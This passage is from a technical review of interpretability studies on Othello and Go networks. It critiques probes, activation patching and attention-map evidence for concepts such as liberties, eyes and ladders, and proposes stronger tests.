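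The main problem with this argument is that the probes read only the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing an Othello model's board representation had no effect at the last layer, though it worked in the middle layers. A model that had already used the board to find legal moves would no longer need it at the last layer, which could explain why the two gradients are at right angles. A model can also represent the board correctly and still miscalculate which moves are legal. The results are good evidence that the final move scores don't depend on the last layer's board representation, but "no causal role" is too strong for the model as a whole. Editing the middle layers of the same 24 models would be a much better test.

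Vafa and colleagues asked whether models rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained models on a small number of labelled games, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should predict the same label for two games that reach the same board, and should often predict different labels for different boards. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

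| Transformer | Same answer for the same board | Different answers for different boards |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello first | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained to predict Othello moves first | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer treat identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. The other four types of network tested also got worse at telling different boards apart, though they got better at treating identical boards alike. All the trained models were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues infer that the models tend to learn in terms of legal moves instead of boards.

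This is consistent with the successful edits. A model could compute the board in its middle layers, use it to find the legal moves, and keep mainly those moves in its last layers. New training might then build on the legal moves because they are closest to the output. The edits measure what affects the original prediction, while this test measures what the model carries over to a new task. The findings do count against the broader claim that a model with a readable board will use it whenever it would help.

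A Go model could have a similar limitation, but because almost every empty point is a legal move, it would probably group positions by their good moves instead. When it learned a new task, it would then treat two groups of stones with the same key point alike, even if their liberty counts differed. Retraining the model on a few hundred random labels for liberty counts would test this. If it often confused counts that call for the same move, but editing the liberty direction still changed its captures, the model would be using liberties to choose moves without relying on them more generally.

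## What has been found inside Go networks

Researchers have looked inside at least six neural networks that play Go, but only one is a sequence model that reads a serialized board. Four are convolutional networks, which receive the board as a grid, whereas a sequence model has to learn which points are neighbours. The sixth, ResTNet, mixes convolutional and transformer blocks.

| Network | Type | Input | What it learned from |
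|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death model | GPT-style transformer | Serialized board | Moves in tsumego |
| Imitation network | Convolutional | Stones sorted by liberties, and ko | 228,000 games |
| ELF OpenGo | Convolutional | Recent board positions | Self-play |
| Wu's move predictor | Convolutional | Board and recent moves | Human moves |
| Leela Zero | Convolutional | Last eight board positions and the side to play | Self-play |
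| ResTNet (full-size version) | Convolutional and transformer blocks | Board | One million human games |

### A sequence model for life and death

Yang, Meng and Wen trained a GPT-style model to predict moves in tsumego from serialized boards, without giving it the rules. In the abstract of their article in the journal *AI*, they report finding structured representations of liberties, eyes and group status in the model's activations. They read these representations with a "Multi-Aspect World Probe", a modular set of probes that separates the concepts into orthogonal dimensions. They also edited the activations and measured how the predicted moves changed. No other study in this section both looks for all three concepts and tests whether the network uses them.

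The abstract reports 94.7% for "sequence correctness" and 92.1% for "outcome validity". Both scores measure how well the model plays, not how accurately a probe predicts liberties, eyes or group status.

Even as measures of play, the scores are hard to interpret without definitions. If a sequence counts as correct only when every move in it is right, each correct sequence should reach the right outcome, so outcome validity (92.1%) should not be lower than sequence correctness (94.7%) on the same problems. If 94.7% is instead the share of single moves that match the solution, and mistakes are independent, the model would get every move of a five-move line right only 0.947⁵ ≈ 76% of the time. An outcome score of 92.1% would then mean that many other lines also worked. If "correct" only means legal, 94.7% is a weak result, since the best Othello-GPT almost never predicted an illegal move.

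Good play does not show that a network judges group status correctly. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a vision transformer won two of three games against professionals but misjudged ring-shaped groups.

The abstract gives no probe scores, so the case for the three concepts depends on details in the full paper. A reader should check the following:

| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
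| Whether the model has a causal mask, and at which symbols the probes read | With a mask, activations at early symbols cannot reflect the whole board |
| Whether the input gives the side to play and the group in question | The outcome of an unsettled group depends on who plays first |
| How the labels define an eye, and who or what decided each group's status | Position 2 has one eye or none, depending on the definition |
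| How many groups are alive, dead and unsettled | If most are unsettled, always guessing "unsettled" scores well |
| Whether related problems appear in both the training and test sets | A probe could recognize near-copies |
| How the same probes score on the raw board and on an untrained model | The board alone determines the liberties |
| Whether the probe's design forces the dimensions to be orthogonal | If so, the right angles reveal nothing about the model |
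| What the edits changed, and how the effect compares with control edits | Almost any damage can make the key move less likely |

The raw-board comparison matters most for liberties and the control edits for status. The abstract makes it plausible that probes can recover all three concepts from this model, but it does not report how much training added to what the board already shows.

### Eyes on the board and in the commentary

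Tomlin and colleagues provide the most detailed published probe scores for eyes in Go. They collected games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed other players' games until 2016. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

They labelled this collection in two ways, using simple rules to detect eyes, cuts, ladders and walls on the board, and a word search to record which of 30 common Go terms each comment used. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe for yes-or-no labels, to every layer of the two networks and to the raw board. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is chance. For each label, they took the best average score of any layer.

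| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the board, average | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments, average | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" (an attack on a stone in the corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "Life" | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The labels behind the high pattern scores are simple. The rule for eyes counts any connected empty region completely surrounded by stones of one colour. In position 1, C1 still counts as an eye after a white stone on D2 makes it false. The rule also misses any eye that contains dead opposing stones. A probe could therefore match these labels perfectly without distinguishing real eyes from false ones.

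A label for whether the board contains any eyes would also be easy to guess from the number of stones, because eyes are rare in the opening and common late in the game. The raw-board probe is the right baseline for detecting such shortcuts. But the averages above use the best layer for each label, so they don't show how much the network's own layers improved on the raw board. Tomlin and colleagues found that patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, and point out that simple rules can find these patterns on the raw board.

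Another problem is that the imitation network's input already sorts each player's stones into three classes by number of liberties, so only a probe for a finer count could show what the network had learned. ELF OpenGo would be a much better network to probe for liberties because its input doesn't include liberty counts.

The comments contain information that no simple rule captures, but they are noisy labels. Reviewers often don't mention obvious eyes and ataris, and they also mention things that never happened in the game. Even a network that identified every eye correctly could not predict every use of the word "eye". An AUC of 0.67 is hard to judge because nobody has measured the highest AUC these labels allow.

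In the paper's two controls, Go terms were significantly easier to predict than 60 ordinary words (p = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵), and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure their size. ELF OpenGo was not compared with an untrained copy.

The control word "opponents" did surprisingly well, scoring 0.85 and 0.89, far above "eye" or "alive". Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words correlate with particular Go concepts, which may be right. But games average about 48 comments each, and a reviewer who likes a word may use it throughout. If the ten-fold cross-validation put comments from one game in both the training and test data, the probes could have identified the game and predicted the reviewer's vocabulary from that. Tomlin and colleagues don't say whether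 they kept each game's comments in a single fold.

Some of the best-predicted terms, such as "pincer" and "fuseki" (the opening), belong to the start of the game, so the number of stones on the board could also help predict them. Predicting these terms well is therefore weak evidence of sophisticated concepts.

ELF OpenGo scores higher than the imitation network for "eye" and "atari". This may be because stronger networks represent these concepts better, but the two networks differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm it. Tomlin and colleagues warn that the difference in inputs could be responsible. For "atari", though, that difference should favour the imitation network, whose input directly marks which stones have one liberty.

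This is good evidence that both networks' activations contain information related to what reviewers discuss, but weak evidence about group status, because "alive" and "life" were among the harder terms to predict. The study also did not edit the activations, so it does not show that either network uses the information the probes found.

### A territory map from move prediction

Probing starts from a concept the researcher has chosen. Another approach is to look directly at the activations for familiar patterns. *Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go* (Pang and Ito, 2021) uses visualization methods from image recognition to study the intermediate layers of a move-prediction network and how they change during training.

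David Wu had tried something similar in December 2017 with a small convolutional network trained only to predict human moves. One part of the network computed 16 maps of the board, summarized each map in a few numbers, and used the results to adjust its move predictions everywhere. Wu displayed the maps for various positions and could interpret most of them:

| Number of maps | What they seemed to track |
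|---|---|
| 4 | The stage of the game |
| 5 | The last two moves, in ways that were hard to interpret |
| 1 | Ko fights that mattered |
| 4 | Urgent areas or weak groups |
| 2 | Areas controlled by each player |

The last pair is remarkable because the network was trained without being given the winner, the score or the owner of any point. Knowing who controls an area helps to predict moves, since players rarely add stones where the outcome is already clear. Wu's later ownership maps are a different kind of evidence because, as lightvector explains in *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, the network behind them was trained directly on who owned each point.

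A network could produce a plausible territory map in many positions by marking each point according to the nearest stones, which takes little understanding of Go. A map from one of Wu's later move-prediction networks is more convincing evidence of understanding, because the network treated a white group in the upper right as dead. A map based only on nearby stones would probably have given that area to White.

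But this is only one position, with no score or baseline. A proper test would compare the map's values for living and dead stones across many games, and check whether the map beats a simple map of distances to the nearest black and white stones.

Wu had better evidence that the network used its ko map. After a player captured in a ko, the map became active and the network's suggested moves included threats on distant parts of the board. When there was no ko, they no longer did. Ordinary convolutions could not easily have carried the information that far, so it probably travelled through the summarized maps. Removing the whole summarizing part from a larger network made its early predictions worse, raising the loss by about 0.04. These results don't isolate the territory maps, so their effect on the moves is unknown.

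Wu got more direct evidence about eyes by changing a network's design. In one test position, the opponent had made one of a group's eyes false, so the group needed to make another eye elsewhere. The network found the right move when the two places were close together, but missed it when they were too far apart. Wu then added a layer that takes the maximum of each activation over a chain and shares it with every stone in the chain. The new network found the move at any distance, as long as the stones were solidly connected.

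This suggests that the original network could respond to a false eye but could not carry the information far enough. The improvement hardly mattered in ordinary play. The new network won 292 of 600 games against the old one, and its move predictions were slightly worse. A network can therefore predict ordinary moves well without handling eyes properly across long chains, and a probe tested mainly on compact groups would miss this failure.

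Wu's work on ladders also shows that a network can have the relevant information without always using it. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly puts a chain in atari as the defender extends it diagonally across the board. Wu gave a network an input that marked the chains a ladder would capture. The network then handled most ladders well, but in some positions it still played moves to save stones that the input marked as lost. A probe could have recovered the right answer from the input alone. Wu suspects that such positions were too rare in the training games, because strong players don't run from a ladder that works.

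### How Leela Zero reads ladders

The best causal evidence from inside a Go network also concerns ladders. It comes from Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program. Leela Zero's largest network has 40 layers, each with 256 numbers, called channels, for every point on the board. Unlike KataGo, Leela Zero is not given information about liberties or ladders as input, so it has to compute from the stones whether a ladder succeeds.

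A ladder normally ends at the edge of the board, where the attacker captures the whole chain. It fails if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the right place along the path. In 2023, interpretability researchers built 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they contained a breaker. The network gave the attacker's ladder move an average log probability of −0.925 (equivalent to 39.7%) without the breaker and −3.375 (3.4%) with it, which shows that the network responds to the breaker, at least in these positions.

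To find out how, the researchers used activation patching, which copies selected activations from one run of a network into another. They ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced some of its activations with those from the board with one. They measured the result as

effect = (log *p*_patched − log *p*_without) / (log *p*_with − log *p*_without)

where *p* is the probability of the ladder move. An effect of 0 means the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means they reproduced the breaker's full effect.

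Copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to reduce the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most influential channel had an effect of only 15.7%. The copied activations are 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, a tiny part of what the network computes.

Information in Leela Zero can move at most two points per layer in each direction. In one example, the ladder breaker was far enough away to need at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and the channel's response had formed by the fourth layer. The network seems to use the information almost as soon as it can arrive.

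Channel 118 seems to signal that a stone in a certain direction could break a ladder, whether or not there is a ladder to break. In another test, the researchers moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder. The predicted moves changed completely, but the channel stayed nearly the same, so it is not a ladder detector. Other parts of the network must determine when its signal matters.

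Training a probe only on ladder positions could easily have hidden this distinction. Channel 118 would have predicted whether the ladder works, and editing it would have changed the move as expected. Positions without a ladder are needed to see that the label was too specific. A supposed "alive" direction in a Go model needs the same test, on boards where its usual cause is present but the group is not alive.

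The patching result is also limited because the paired boards differ by one stone, so any channel that carries information about that stone can affect the move. The large effect shows that most of the information travels through channel 118, but not that the channel already encodes the ladder's result. The researchers also only partly explained how the channel forms its signal. They identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together these reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect.

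The finding also covers a narrow set of positions. The main experiment used one ladder direction and two starting lengths, and the network was much worse at judging shorter or longer ladders. Other directions seem to have similar channels of their own, which suggests that a network need not use one general representation for what a player regards as a single concept.

Several of Leela Zero's channels are shifted down by one row, which leaves the top row free to store how good it would be to pass. A probe that reads only the activations at a point's own location could miss information stored one row below. Sequence models may likewise store information about a point at another symbol.

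No comparable causal study has examined liberties in Leela Zero. Players have found positions where it fails to recognize that a large group is in atari, which suggests that it lacks a reliable general way to count liberties. These mistakes fit Wu's view that networks rely on rules of thumb, but we can't tell from them what the network computes.

### What attention maps leave open

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* uses attention maps to show which points exchange information in ResTNet's transformer blocks. Each map shows how strongly one point attends to every other point in one attention head.

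Three of the maps show patterns familiar to Go players, and the paper interprets them as the concepts of life and death, uncertain territory and ladders. The first map highlights only the white stones that remain alive until the end of the game. The second highlights territory that neither player has secured, and the third highlights three black stones and a distant stone they can escape to.

That is possible, but three maps are very little evidence. The full-size network has three transformer blocks with four heads each, so each position produces 3 × 4 × 361 = 4,332 maps, and some will probably resemble a known concept by chance. The three maps come from different heads and hand-picked points, and the paper does not report how often the same heads show the same patterns in other games.

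The colours can also exaggerate the pattern, because the paper rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. If a point drew equally on all 361 points, each would have a weight of about 0.0028. After rescaling, weights between 0.002 and 0.004 could look as dramatic as weights between 0 and 0.1.

Even a strong and consistent attention pattern would show only where the head gets information, not what that information is. Three convolutional blocks precede the first transformer block, so the vector at a white stone can already reflect everything within six points of it. The head might be collecting information about the stone's group, the surrounding territory or the stage of the game, and later layers might not use that information.

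Researchers could test these questions by measuring how much attention the head gives to living and dead white stones across many games, and comparing the result with that of an untrained network. They could then block the head's access to the living stones and check whether the network's moves or ownership predictions change.

ResTNet also has an output that predicts ownership, but it learned from labels showing who owned each point at the end of the game. Its success shows that a network with this design can learn to judge groups, but doesn't show that learning to predict moves is enough to teach it that skill.

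The paper's ladder probe is better evidence, but its scores of 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for ResTNet depend on the size of the probe's output as well as its sign. The output runs from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as wrong. A probe whose outputs usually had the right sign could therefore score very badly if most of them fell within that range. Part of ResTNet's advantage may come from outputs that are further from zero, and an AUC would show how much.

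The paper overstates its case when it argues that the probe could not recognize ladders unless the network had already learned about them, because a sufficiently flexible probe could work some ladders out from the stones. The paper reports no results for an untrained network or the raw board, comparisons that would help rule this out. The ladders also came from the game collection used to train the networks, so the networks may have learned from some of the test positions.

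### How far the results apply to sequence models

Of the five other networks, Wu's move predictor has the training goal closest to that of a next-move sequence model. If its territory map is genuine, training to predict human moves can be enough to produce a rough representation of ownership, and there is no obvious reason this should require convolution. But Wu's network was trained on whole games, where territory affects many moves, and a model trained only on tsumego would benefit less from representing it.

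Findings about which layers of a convolutional network represent a concept apply less well to sequence models. Convolution makes local patterns easy to compute in early layers but limits how quickly information can cross the board. A sequence model can connect distant points in its first layer, but its architecture doesn't make local patterns as easy to compute. We should not expect both kinds of network to represent eyes in the same layers.

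ResTNet is closer to a sequence model, since its transformer blocks use one vector for each point. But it also uses convolution, and its attention receives the relative positions of points. In experiments on 9×9 boards, a version with six convolutional blocks won 54.6% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, while one with six transformer blocks won 39.85%. This suggests that convolution helps, but the transformer version had less than half as many parameters, which may explain part of the gap.

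The methods transfer to sequence models more easily than the findings do. Activation patching works in a transformer, and positions 1 and 2 are a natural pair for it because they differ only at B1. With a causal mask, the activations at symbols before B1 are the same in both positions, so copying them would change nothing. Copying the activations at B1 could change the predicted move, but perhaps only because they encode the black stone there.

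A test for group status would need to copy activations from a board where B1 is still empty but Black's group is alive for another reason, such as a connection to living stones elsewhere. If this made the model less likely to play B1, a stone already there could not explain the change. The test would also need a control board with similar extra stones that do not save the group, just as the Leela Zero experiment needed boards without a ladder.
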